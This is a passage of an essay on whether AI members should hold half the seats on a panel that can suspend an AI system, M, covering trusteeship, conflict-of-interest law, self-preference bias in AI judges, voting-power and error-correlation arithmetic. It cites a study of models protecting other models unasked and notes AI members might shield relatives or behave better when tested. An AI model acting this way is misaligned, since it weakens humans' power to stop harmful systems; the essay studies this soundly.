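Protection can also be substantial. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend that developers permanently store enough information about their most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. They suggest that spending around 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs on this may be reasonable. If the panel suspended M under such a rule, the developer would have to keep a copy, and a later panel could reverse the decision. M would lose much less than if the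 developer deleted it, and the humans would keep their power to stop it from harming people.

Protection is also easier than a vote to adjust when we are unsure whether M has interests. If the chance is 1 per cent, we can take a small precaution, such as storing a copy. But an AI member's vote counts just as much towards blocking a suspension whether the chance is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and the benefit applicants are harmed if the suspension is blocked. Farzulla proposes a graduated scheme for this reason. Developers would first keep records of what they do to a system and justify it, and AI systems would gain rights to consultation or a veto only if the evidence became much stronger.

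The weakness of this reply is that M would depend on others to protect it. Men once told women they did not need the vote because their husbands and fathers would look after their interests, but the husbands and fathers often didn't. People who cannot vote are easy to neglect, and M could be even easier to neglect, since protecting it might cost its developer money and few people would notice if the developer stopped.

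*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* considers whether a company could solve this problem by appointing a welfare officer to defend Emma's interests. The paper says this may well be necessary but is far from sufficient, because Emma is also subject to laws and institutions outside the company. A seat on one panel would be insufficient for the same reason. A trustee who does not answer to the company alone might do better. New Zealand has tried a similar arrangement for a river.

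### The guardians of the Whanganui River

In March 2017, New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person, called Te Awa Tupua. A river cannot speak in court or sign a document, so two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua and act in its name.

According to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, the two guardians speak for the river, promote and protect its health, and exercise a landowner's powers over land that belongs to it. They must act only in the river's interests. Their powers over the land make their role more than advisory.

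The Crown (the national government) nominates one guardian, and the iwi (Māori tribes) nominate the other. The Whanganui Chronicle reports that each side must agree to the other's choice. Farzulla describes the second guardian as the appointee of the local Whanganui iwi, but Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed* lists eight iwi that made the appointment jointly with the Crown.

The first guardians were Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia. When Turia stepped down, Keria Ponga replaced her, and RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports that the two guardians would serve for the next three years. According to Scoop, Ponga had held a leadership role in the body that manages the settlement for Whanganui iwi, so a guardian can have ties to one of the appointing sides. But the duty to serve only the river and the need for both sides to agree make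 it harder for either side to use a guardian as its delegate.

The two seats are split equally between the Crown and the iwi, not between the river and the people who live beside it. Both guardians work for the river.

In a similar arrangement for M, its developer and a regulator might each nominate one trustee, subject to the other's approval. The trustees could see all the evidence, argue for a lesser remedy than suspension and appeal against the panel's decision. They could also control M's stored copy, much as the river's guardians control its land. None of this would require an AI member on the panel or give anyone a veto over suspending M.

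The comparison fails because trustees would know less about M's interests than about a river's. People can measure pollution in a river and count its fish, and the iwi have lived with the Whanganui for centuries. Nobody has a comparable way to find out what is good for M. An AI member might well predict what M would choose, especially if it came from the same family of models, but that helps only if M's choices are a good guide to its interests.

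### Preferences that a developer can write

We normally assume that adults who vote for their own interests have some idea of what those interests are. But a developer can train an AI system to have the preferences that guide its vote. Suppose M's developer also supplies the panel's AI members. It could train them to want models like M to keep running, so that they vote against suspension, or train them not to mind, so that they vote for suspension whenever that suits the company. Either way, the developer would control three votes, and the other members would learn little from them about what is good for an AI system.

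Commercial pressure could distort the evidence in both directions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects companies to make AI companions that act as if they have feelings, because customers will want them. It also expects developers to be tempted to train systems to prefer servitude, reject the idea of digital rights or deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth is. If an AI member says that suspension would be terrible for M, or that M would not mind, it may be saying so because its developer had a commercial reason to train it that way.

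In an extreme case from the story of Emma, she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, so the company deletes the belief and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. If the company then offered her a vote on how it treats AI systems, she would probably support the company.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* also discusses Sun Probe, an example from the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers designed it to want to plunge into the sun and to regard the mission as its own free choice. It would sincerely vote for the mission, but its vote would be better evidence of its makers' plans than of whether they had treated it well.

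Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI system's informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, particularly when someone has engineered that consent, though they do not think it is generally wrong to design a system to have particular motives. They think developers should try not to create a mind that would probably lead a miserable life, even if it would be glad to exist. To follow this advice, developers need some evidence about how the system's life goes besides its own reports.

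Other people shape human preferences too, and Farzulla stresses that moods, biases and unconscious processes affect human decisions, so human consent is never fully informed either. But no company can rewrite a human panel member's values overnight, test the result on a thousand practice motions and put the same values into two other members. If anyone could do this to the human members, their votes would be worthless as well.

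Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving earlier versions of an AI system and letting them approve or veto later changes to its values, as a protection against harmful modification. The panel could refuse to seat an updated AI member until its previous version had approved the update. This would stop a developer from quietly changing a member's preferences just before a vote. It wouldn't help if the first version already had the preferences the developer wanted.

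Manufactured preferences also weaken the other two arguments. A vote does not check a developer's power if the developer can decide how the voter will vote. And if developers could reliably remove an AI system's wish to resist, they would not need to offer it a vote to prevent resistance. The safety argument applies when developers cannot control what the system wants. In that case its vote may be its own, but humans also have more reason to worry about how the system will use it.

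### What would justify half the seats

Even if some future AI system does have a claim to a vote, that would support only one of the three AI seats on the panel of six.

Bostrom and Shulman are sympathetic to digital minds but do not argue for equal political power. One of their tentative propositions is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon. But they add that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. For instance, the law might limit the political power of copies that someone made through illegal mass replication.

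They also argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society "must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that digital beings with moral standing seem to deserve political representation, but points out that one vote per running copy would favour whichever beings copied themselves fastest. A fixed number of AI seats would avoid this problem, but one seat would avoid it as well as three.

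Bostrom and Shulman want advanced digital minds to eventually play a major role in shaping the future, but they do not propose a share of votes for AI systems. Their recommendations for existing systems are closer to trusteeship. They wrote in 2023 that such systems would depend on human advocates, and they recommended that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the systems' interests, with more resources and independence over time.

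Holding three of the six seats gives the AI members a veto. If they held only one or two, the humans could still suspend M on their own. An argument for giving AI systems half the seats therefore has to show that they should be able to block decisions, not only that they should have a say.

One way to defend equal seats would be to claim that AI systems have as much at stake as humans. Farzulla offers a formula for how well voice matches stakes. When there are only two groups, it reduces to

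L = 1 − |s − v|

where s is the AI systems' share of the total stakes, v is their share of the voice, and a perfect match scores 1. Farzulla calls this score legitimacy, although it measures only one thing that might contribute to legitimacy.

Suppose AI systems have a tenth of what is at stake in the decision about M, and each seat counts as an equal share of voice. Giving AI systems three of the six seats scores 0.6, giving them one scores about 0.93, and giving them none scores 0.9. Excluding AI systems therefore scores higher than giving them half the seats, even though the measure was designed to support AI standing. Three seats would be the best match only if AI systems had more than five-twelfths (about 42 per cent) of the stakes.

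Nobody can measure these stakes precisely, and seats are only a rough guide to influence. But it is hard to see how the AI share could be that high when the humans include everyone M might wrongly refuse housing. Someone who believes in very large AI populations might reach that share by counting every system a precedent could affect, but they would also have to count every person it could affect and show that the AI systems have interests.

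A defender of equal seats could instead compare humans and AI systems to two countries that set up a joint commission with equal numbers of members, whatever their populations. Countries can agree to this because each has its own government, which can choose its members and withdraw from the agreement. AI systems cannot withdraw, and no community of AI systems has chosen the AI members. If AI systems one day owned property and bargained independently, as Salib and Goldstein imagine, they might negotiate for equal seats on some bodies, and humans would have to decide whether the deal was worth making.

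A narrower veto would be easier to defend. The rules could let a human trustee, or a single AI member, block the permanent deletion of M but not its suspension. That would protect M from an irreversible loss, and the panel could still suspend M the same day if it were harming people.

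## The objection that no one should judge their own case

Even a single AI member with a narrow veto over M's deletion would be ruling on a system much like itself, perhaps one built by the same company. This conflicts with the own-case rule, the legal principle that no one may judge their own case.

The rule goes back to Roman law. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, cites an English case of 1610 about a college of physicians that could punish people for practising medicine without a licence. The court held that the college could not be judge, minister and party at once. M's developer would be in a similar position if it ran M, argued for M before the panel and supplied the panel's AI members.

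### Bias and the appearance of bias

The rule guards against actual bias, because a judge with something to gain may decide wrongly. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a trial before a judge with a financial interest in a guilty verdict had violated the defendant's rights.

The rule against judging one's own case also guards against the appearance of bias. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have judged a dispute between a canal company and a landowner, because he owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. But a landowner who loses to a company has little reason to accept the result if the judge owns shares in that company, however careful the judgment was.

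These two rationales call for different remedies. Tests might show that a particular AI member judges M fairly, which would address the worry about actual bias. But a benefit applicant who learned that M's developer had built three of the judges could still reasonably distrust them.

Vermeule describes how courts have extended the rule from judges who are parties to the case to judges with money at stake, and then to judges whose friends or relatives have money at stake. A judge's interest in the precedent a ruling sets can also be disqualifying. In *Aetna v. Lavoie*, a state supreme court justice took part in a ruling that would affect a similar lawsuit of his own, and the US Supreme Court found that this violated Aetna's right to due process. An AI member that votes on M under a rule that could later apply to itself is in much the same position, if it has any interest in staying switched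 on.

The best-known exception is the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case they have an interest in if nobody else could hear it. Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, quotes the formula "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges had sued over laws that stopped or reduced their pay rises in four successive years. Every federal judge had a stake in the result, so the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case despite its justices' own interest. It found for the judges on two of the years and against them on the other two.

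Vermeule thinks the rule that no one should judge their own case is a half-truth, because public institutions routinely break it. Many legislators set their own salaries, and each US Supreme Court justice decides requests for their own recusal. On this view, critics of an institution have to show that it could avoid the conflict of interest, and that avoiding it would be worth the resulting loss of expertise, independence or motivation.

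This is a fair standard, but AI votes on M's suspension seem to fail it. Humans with no stake in M's developer could vote instead, and the panel could keep most of the AI members' expertise by making them advisers.

### M, its relatives and its rivals

If the rules let M take one of the AI seats, M would literally be judging its own case. If M has interests, it could lose by being shut down. Whether or not it has any, its developer could lose the income M brings in. Recusing M would deal with M's own interest, but it would deal with the developer's only if M's replacement came from a different developer.

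A copy of M would have the same conflict of interest, since an order to suspend M would presumably cover every copy. A different version of M is harder to assess. An older version could gain from the suspension, because the developer might bring the previous version back into service if it had to withdraw M. But the developer would probably still want to keep M running, whichever version held the seat. Removing the developer's interest from the panel would require every model from that developer to step aside.

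The choice of model version can affect a decision even when the model isn't judging a related model. Wolters Kluwer's article on choosing AI arbitrators, by three people from the dispute-resolution platform Kleros, reports a test on 99 customer disputes at a cryptocurrency exchange. Two successive versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached the same decision in 88 of them. In 10 of the other 11, the older version ruled for the customer and the newer one for the company. A company that knew this would have reason to insist on the newer version. The article suggests recording which model and version decides a case and letting the parties challenge that choice.

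A model from a rival developer has a different conflict of interest. Its developer could win M's customers if the panel suspends M, but the same precedent could later be used against the developer's own products. An outsider can't easily tell which interest is stronger. The model, if it has interests, is affected only through the precedent. If it were recused, its replacement might well come from another rival. The panel could instead look for a model from a university or public body that sells nothing in M's market, if a good enough one exists.

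Recusal could also protect M by leaving the panel of six unable to suspend it. Suspension takes four votes, so if all three AI members step aside because they are M's relatives, the three humans will be one vote short unless the rules provide substitutes or lower the threshold.

### Panels on which interested sides sit

Defenders of AI seats can reply that human law often lets interested parties choose their judges. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* describes the typical arbitration panel, for which each party appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints a third as chair. Vermeule quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that nobody was fit to arbitrate their own cause, but that if one party may judge, fairness requires letting the other judge too. On this reasoning, if humans judge AI systems, AI systems should also have seats.

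Arbitrators seem to favour whoever appointed them. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, found this tendency among professional arbitrators in survey experiments with arbitration experts around the world. They varied who had made the appointment to separate this effect from the parties' habit of picking sympathetic people. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, objects that most empirical claims about such bias are deeply flawed in substance and method. Even if the bias is real, a three-member tribunal can cope with it, because the two party-appointed arbitrators offset each other and the chair decides.

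Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* discusses not telling arbitrators which party appointed them. This should make them less likely to favour that party, but a party could still pick someone whose views it liked. This problem would be much worse with an AI member, because a developer can train the views it wants into the AI.

Arbitration by interested sides is acceptable because the parties have equal power to appoint arbitrators, they agree to the arrangement, a neutral person presides, and a court can set aside an award if the arbitrators were partial or corrupt. The panel of six does poorly on most of these conditions.

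Having equal numbers of humans and AI systems on the panel does not by itself give M's developer and the people M has harmed equal power to appoint members. They would have equal power if the claimants picked the three humans and the developer picked the three AI members. But the panel would then be balanced because each party had picked three members, and it would still be balanced if the developer picked three humans instead.

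Consent to the panel is possible but would be incomplete. A contract between M's developer and an association of benefit claimants would not cover applicants outside the association. If a regulator imposed the panel, the developer would not have agreed to it either. M's own agreement would count for little, because its developer can train it to agree.

The panel also has no neutral chair. If the humans vote one way and the AI members vote the other, they tie, and M keeps running. A neutral tie-breaker would help, but it would be a seventh member.

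Court review is the easiest condition to meet, since a contract or statute could provide for it. Proving bias would be harder. A party who suspects a human arbitrator of bias can look for shareholdings or past work for the other side, but to investigate a model they would need to know how its developer trained it, which the developer may refuse to reveal.

*Langborger v. Sweden*, a 1989 case at the European Court of Human Rights, shows why balanced numbers are not enough. In 1982 Rolf Langborger rented a flat near Stockholm. His lease bound him to whatever rent a landlords' union and a tenants' union negotiated, and the tenants' union received 0.3 per cent of the rent for its work. Langborger wanted to negotiate for himself. The Swedish court that heard his case had two judges and two lay members, one nominated by the landlords' federation and the other by the national tenants' union.

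In *Langborger v Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the involvement of two lay members violated Langborger's right to an impartial tribunal, because the organisations that had nominated them both had interests contrary to his. In an ordinary rent dispute, the two lay members would have balanced each other. The tribunal's two judges could have outvoted them, because the president had a casting vote to break ties. Judge Pinheiro Farinha (1989) relied partly on this in a dissent, but the majority still found a violation.

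The same court reached the opposite result in *AB Kurt Kellermann v. Sweden* (2004). A small textile company had refused to sign a union's collective agreement, and it lost in Sweden's Labour Court. Two of the seven members who heard the case were employers' nominees, two were unions' nominees and three were neutral. The company belonged to no employers' association, so it argued that nobody on the court represented it. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, the European court replied that accepting this argument would mean the Labour Court was partial in every dispute involving an unaffiliated party. This reply addresses consequences more than fairness. But one of the two employers' nominees voted against the company, which gives some support to the result.

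The Labour Court also sensibly let only members who represented neither employers nor unions rule on the company's challenge to its membership. The panel of six could not do this. If all six voted on a recusal, the three AI members could keep one another in place.

A benefit applicant could easily end up in Langborger's position. Suppose the government department that uses M to save money picks the three human members, and M's developer supplies the three AI members. The panel would have equal numbers of humans and AI systems, but both bodies that chose its members would want M to keep running.

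### Whether human members are any more neutral

A defender of AI seats can also argue that the objection applies to all-human panels. People benefit from being able to use, alter and delete AI systems as they please, so an all-human panel may be judging its own side's case.

This charge is strongest when the panel decides a general question, such as whether developers may delete unwanted models without giving a reason. Almost everyone who uses AI services gains from keeping them cheap, so it might be impossible to find a neutral human. Hobbes's argument for admitting both sides would then have some force, provided that AI systems have interests to weigh against human ones.

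The charge is much weaker when the motion is to suspend M, because humans have no common interest in the result. M's investors want it to keep running, applicants whom it wrongly refused want it stopped, and most people have little at stake. A human member who owns shares in the developer can step aside for someone who owns none. That leaves only the small interest that anyone might have as a human being. Vermeule puts a judge's fractional share in the interests of the whole government near the outer edge of the own-case rule, and this interest is at least as diffuse.

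The rule of necessity could help either side. If every human has an interest in the general question about deletion, humans may still decide it, as the judges did in *Will*. If every AI system has an interest too, the same rule would let the AI members sit. But they would still have to step aside on M's suspension, because humans without a significant stake are easy to find. And even where the rule lets AI members sit, it does not entitle them to half the seats.

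### How AI systems judge their own work

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems favour their own work when they act as judges. They had eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written which answer.

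The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from about a third of a place for one Qwen model to almost three places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

This does not prove favouritism, because a model may write an answer the way it judges best and then rank it highly for the same reason. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, so a model could sometimes be right to prefer its own answer. The cause may not matter much for the panel, though. If M refused applicants because it misread a rule about savings, a copy of M might well misread it the same way and approve the refusals.

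Hiding M's name from the AI members would probably not solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues showed the models who had written each answer, the preference fell by only 0.09 places, so most of it seems to come from the answers themselves. M's logs would still be in M's style without its name on them.

The evidence that models favour related models is weaker. Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but this average includes each model's rankings of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, separates favouring oneself from favouring related models. Judges built on Qwen favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, a result of nine or more would occur about 7 per cent of the time.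 The pairings also overlap, so this result is suggestive at best.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Overall, the models did not favour their own choices after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models that barely distinguished good choices from bad.

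This changed when the researchers told the models that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Models gave scores about 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, whoever had made the selection. In a similar test on 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility, so the label does not always bias scores upward.

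Labels mattered here but names made little difference in the medical study, possibly because "your own" states directly that the work is the model's, while a model has to infer this from a product name. If so, the panel should at least avoid telling an AI member that it is reviewing its own family's work, though this would be difficult in a hearing where M's developer is a party.

A rival's model might not be neutral either. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that leading AI models can act to protect other models without being asked.

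### From the laboratory to a vote

The studies of AI judges apply fairly well to the review of M's benefit decisions, because an AI member would be assessing something that M wrote. They apply less well to a motion to suspend M, because neither Ansari and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues asked models to decide whether a system should keep running. It is also unclear whether arguing with human members and having to give reasons would reduce a model's bias or only make it better at defending that bias.

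The panel might also judge M against a fixed standard rather than rank it against other systems, and a model can favour itself when ranking but not when scoring. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model in the medical study, ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may be a strict marker. If so, it might vote to suspend M under a fixed standard even though it would rank M above M's competitors.

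A small bias would change an AI member's vote only in close cases. Suppose the member scores M's safety record out of seven and votes for suspension if the score is below 4. If M is its relative and this raises the score by 0.43, the vote changes only when the member would otherwise have given M between 3.57 and 4. But the human members are most likely to disagree in close cases, so a single AI vote could decide the outcome.

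Before giving a model a seat, the panel's designers could show it matching sets of case files about M and about unrelated systems with the same error rates, and check whether it voted more leniently on M. They would have to repeat the test for every new version, and a model might recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real case. Even if it passed without recognising the test, the benefit applicant would still face a judge built by M's developer.

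## How much power equal seats give each side

Suppose the panel removes M's relatives and fills the AI seats with three copies of a model whose developer has no stake in M. This deals with the conflict of interest, but the three copies may amount to one voter with three votes.

### Counting AI members

Human members are easy to count because each has one body and remains the same person throughout a hearing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that "one person, one vote" depends on this. They argue that a future AI system could be a person in political life even if it felt nothing, provided it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. Such a person could split into identical copies, merge them again or restore an earlier version of itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes it should have in a fair election, and leave the question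 open.

Fixing the number of AI seats at three settles how many votes the AI members have, but not what counts as a member. A member could be a model, meaning the trained network itself, or one running copy of that model, which may exist only for the length of the hearing. Three copies of one model can fill all three seats if each copy counts as a member, but only one seat if the model does.

Lawyers face a similar counting problem when AI systems cause harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. Models from other companies join in, and the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. Lawyers would have to decide whether the Claude agents are one actor or 18.

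Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity ties each AI system's actions to a human or company that can answer for them. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents by their lasting goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. The panel of six needs both. If one company runs all three AI members, that company is responsible for three of the six votes. Even if three different companies run them, the AI members may still vote alike if they have the same goals.

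Arbel and colleagues propose achieving thick identity through a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money. This wouldn't work for the panel's seats, because AI members have no money to lose by sitting beside a system with different goals, and a developer could gain from filling every seat with systems that share the developer's goals.

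A more useful question for the panel is how often its members would vote differently after reading the same evidence. Copies of one model can give different answers because there is usually some randomness in how a model writes. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a model's repeated attempts at competition mathematics, reports that the same model with the same instructions makes the same systematic mistakes despite this randomness. Giving the attempts different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem. Assigning the three copies different roles, such as speaking for applicants or for the developer, therefore may not make them vote independently, though deciding a case is a different task from solving a maths problem.

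Adding more copies of the same model would not help much either. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as one model answers a question more times, the winning answer settles on the answer that model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a vote among many copies is more likely to be wrong than a single copy's answer.

### The Banzhaf index for the panel of six

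A member is decisive when changing that member's vote would change the result. To calculate a member's Banzhaf index, count how often that member is decisive across every possible combination of votes, then divide by the total count for all members. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who argued in the 1960s that some members of a New York county board had votes that could never affect the outcome.

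If all six members vote independently, a member is decisive when exactly three of the other five support the motion. This happens in 10 of the 32 ways the other five can vote. This count is the same for every member, so the humans and the AI members each have half the power.

Now suppose that the AI members always vote the same way, as a bloc, while the humans (call them Ana, Ben and Cara) vote independently. A motion still needs four of the six votes. There are seven combinations in which it passes:

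| Who votes for the motion | Votes | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| AI bloc, Ana | 4 | AI bloc, Ana |
| AI bloc, Ben | 4 | AI bloc, Ben |
| AI bloc, Cara | 4 | AI bloc, Cara |
| AI bloc, Ana, Ben | 5 | AI bloc |
| AI bloc, Ana, Cara | 5 | AI bloc |
| AI bloc, Ben, Cara | 5 | AI bloc |
| AI bloc, Ana, Ben, Cara | 6 | AI bloc |

The bloc has seven of the ten decisive positions in the last column and each human has one, so the bloc has 70 per cent of the power with half the seats. Ana's chance of being decisive falls from 10 in 32 (31 per cent) to 1 in 8, because her vote now matters only when the bloc supports the motion and both other humans oppose it.

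This is because the bloc can pass a motion with any one human's vote, while the humans need the whole bloc. If the AI members want to suspend M, they can pick whichever human is easiest to persuade.

On Farzulla's formula, three AI seats score 0.6 if AI systems have a tenth of the stakes. The score drops to 0.4 if we measure voice by voting power instead of seats, which makes equal seats harder to defend as a fair share of influence.

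### What the index leaves out

The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if every voter tossed a fair coin. This is reasonable for judging the rules before anyone knows what cases will come up, but it predicts real members' votes poorly. If strong evidence against a model gives each human, and the bloc as a whole, an 80 per cent chance of voting to suspend, the bloc's share of the decisive positions, weighted by how likely they are, rises to 91 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the bloc's share falls to 56 per cent.

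If the humans also voted as a bloc, the panel would have two voters with three votes each. Neither could pass anything without the other, so each would have half the power. If only Ana and Ben voted together, the AI bloc would have 60 per cent of the power, and the pair and Cara would have 20 per cent each.

The humans could restore the balance only by agreeing to vote together even when they disagree about the case. If Ana is an engineer who thinks M is safe and Ben has spent years helping benefit applicants, both judgements are presumably worth hearing. It is strange to design a panel on which humans must stop voting independently to keep their share of power.

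The index also ignores persuasion. If Cara usually follows the AI members' analysis, they have more power than 70 per cent suggests.

### Whether AI seats make the panel more accurate

AI members might deserve this power if they made the panel's decisions much better. The usual argument that they would is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty.

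If three members are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time when they judge independently, but only 80 per cent when they are identical copies. With nine such independent members, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each of three independent members is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35 per cent of the time. This would matter if AI members were so reluctant to suspend other AI systems that they usually got such cases wrong.

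However, the three AI members vote alongside three humans rather than deciding anything by majority among themselves, and a motion needs four votes. The table below assumes that every member, human or AI, is right 80 per cent of the time and that the humans' errors are independent.

| Panel | Suspends M when it should | Lets M run when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans, two votes needed | 89.6% | 89.6% |
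| Six members, all independent, four votes needed | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Six members, AI members identical, four votes needed | 79.4% | 90.2% |

Three independent AI members help mainly by preventing wrongful suspensions, and hardly improve the panel's chance of stopping a dangerous model. Three humans alone would miss about one dangerous model in ten. Adding three identical AI members would raise that to about two in ten, because when the copies are wrong, they can defeat a motion to suspend even if all three humans are right.

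### The effective number of votes

Real AI members will probably fall between these extremes, neither independent nor identical. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one member's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if the members always err together. Three members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 votes.

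As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of AI members is worth more than two independent votes. This weakens the suggestion, published by Wolters Kluwer, that a tribunal could use dozens of AI models because they are cheap. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate that remains however many models are added. It assumes that a hidden factor makes some questions hard for every AI system. If each system is right 80 per cent of the time and this factor has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of systems would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

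### How similar AI models' errors are

The case for AI seats therefore depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two leaderboards. On a Stanford leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random guessing.

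These figures do not translate directly into effective votes. A motion to suspend M has only two options, so two members who are both wrong always cast the same vote. The number of effective votes therefore depends on whether members are wrong in the same cases.

A smaller test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to this. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65, which would make three AI members worth 1.3 votes. That figure may be too low, because if the researchers rated one résumé oddly, every model would appear wrong about it in the same direction.

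*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated members who are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. If two members with that accuracy agree on 84 per cent, they score 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

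Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On the Stanford leaderboard, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only about two points. So the panel cannot expect better models to reduce shared mistakes.

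Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from a wider group of models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI member from an unconnected developer could therefore be lenient towards M just because the two make similar mistakes.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm these results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 examples, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. When all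 nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about the sentences used, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the result was much the same in a test with definite answers, where the nine models were worth two votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, which is discouraging because AI panel members would presumably have to give reasons.

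*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the panel's work. It gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best model on 90.5 per cent, although on 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right.

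Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help, since the majority did better than 11 of the 15 models. A panel that doesn't know in advance which model is best could still gain from having several. Several models could also be useful as advisers, because a human who sees one model disagree with the rest can look into why.

Human errors are also correlated, though apparently less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by models from three developers and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the typical range for people at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three AI members count as about 1.2 independent votes, while three humans at 0.2 count as about 2.1. But the human figures describe members of a crowd, and three people who discuss a case for a week might influence one another more.

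A simple model applies Kohli's 0.39 to the panel of six by assuming that the AI members share a single judgement 39 per cent of the time and judge independently otherwise, and that every member is still right 80 per cent of the time. The panel then suspends M in about 86 per cent of the cases in which it should, compared with 90 per cent for three humans alone. It lets M run in about 95 per cent of the cases in which it should, compared with 90 per cent for the humans. Three fairly typical AI members would therefore make the panel better at avoiding wrongful suspensions but worse at stopping harmful models. That seems worse overall if a harmful model can wrongly refuse housing benefit to thousands of people.

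This conclusion holds only if the AI members are no more accurate than the humans. If the AI members were right 95 per cent of the time, even three identical copies would improve the panel. But the humans could get most of that improvement by taking the copies' advice.

### Rules for more varied AI seats

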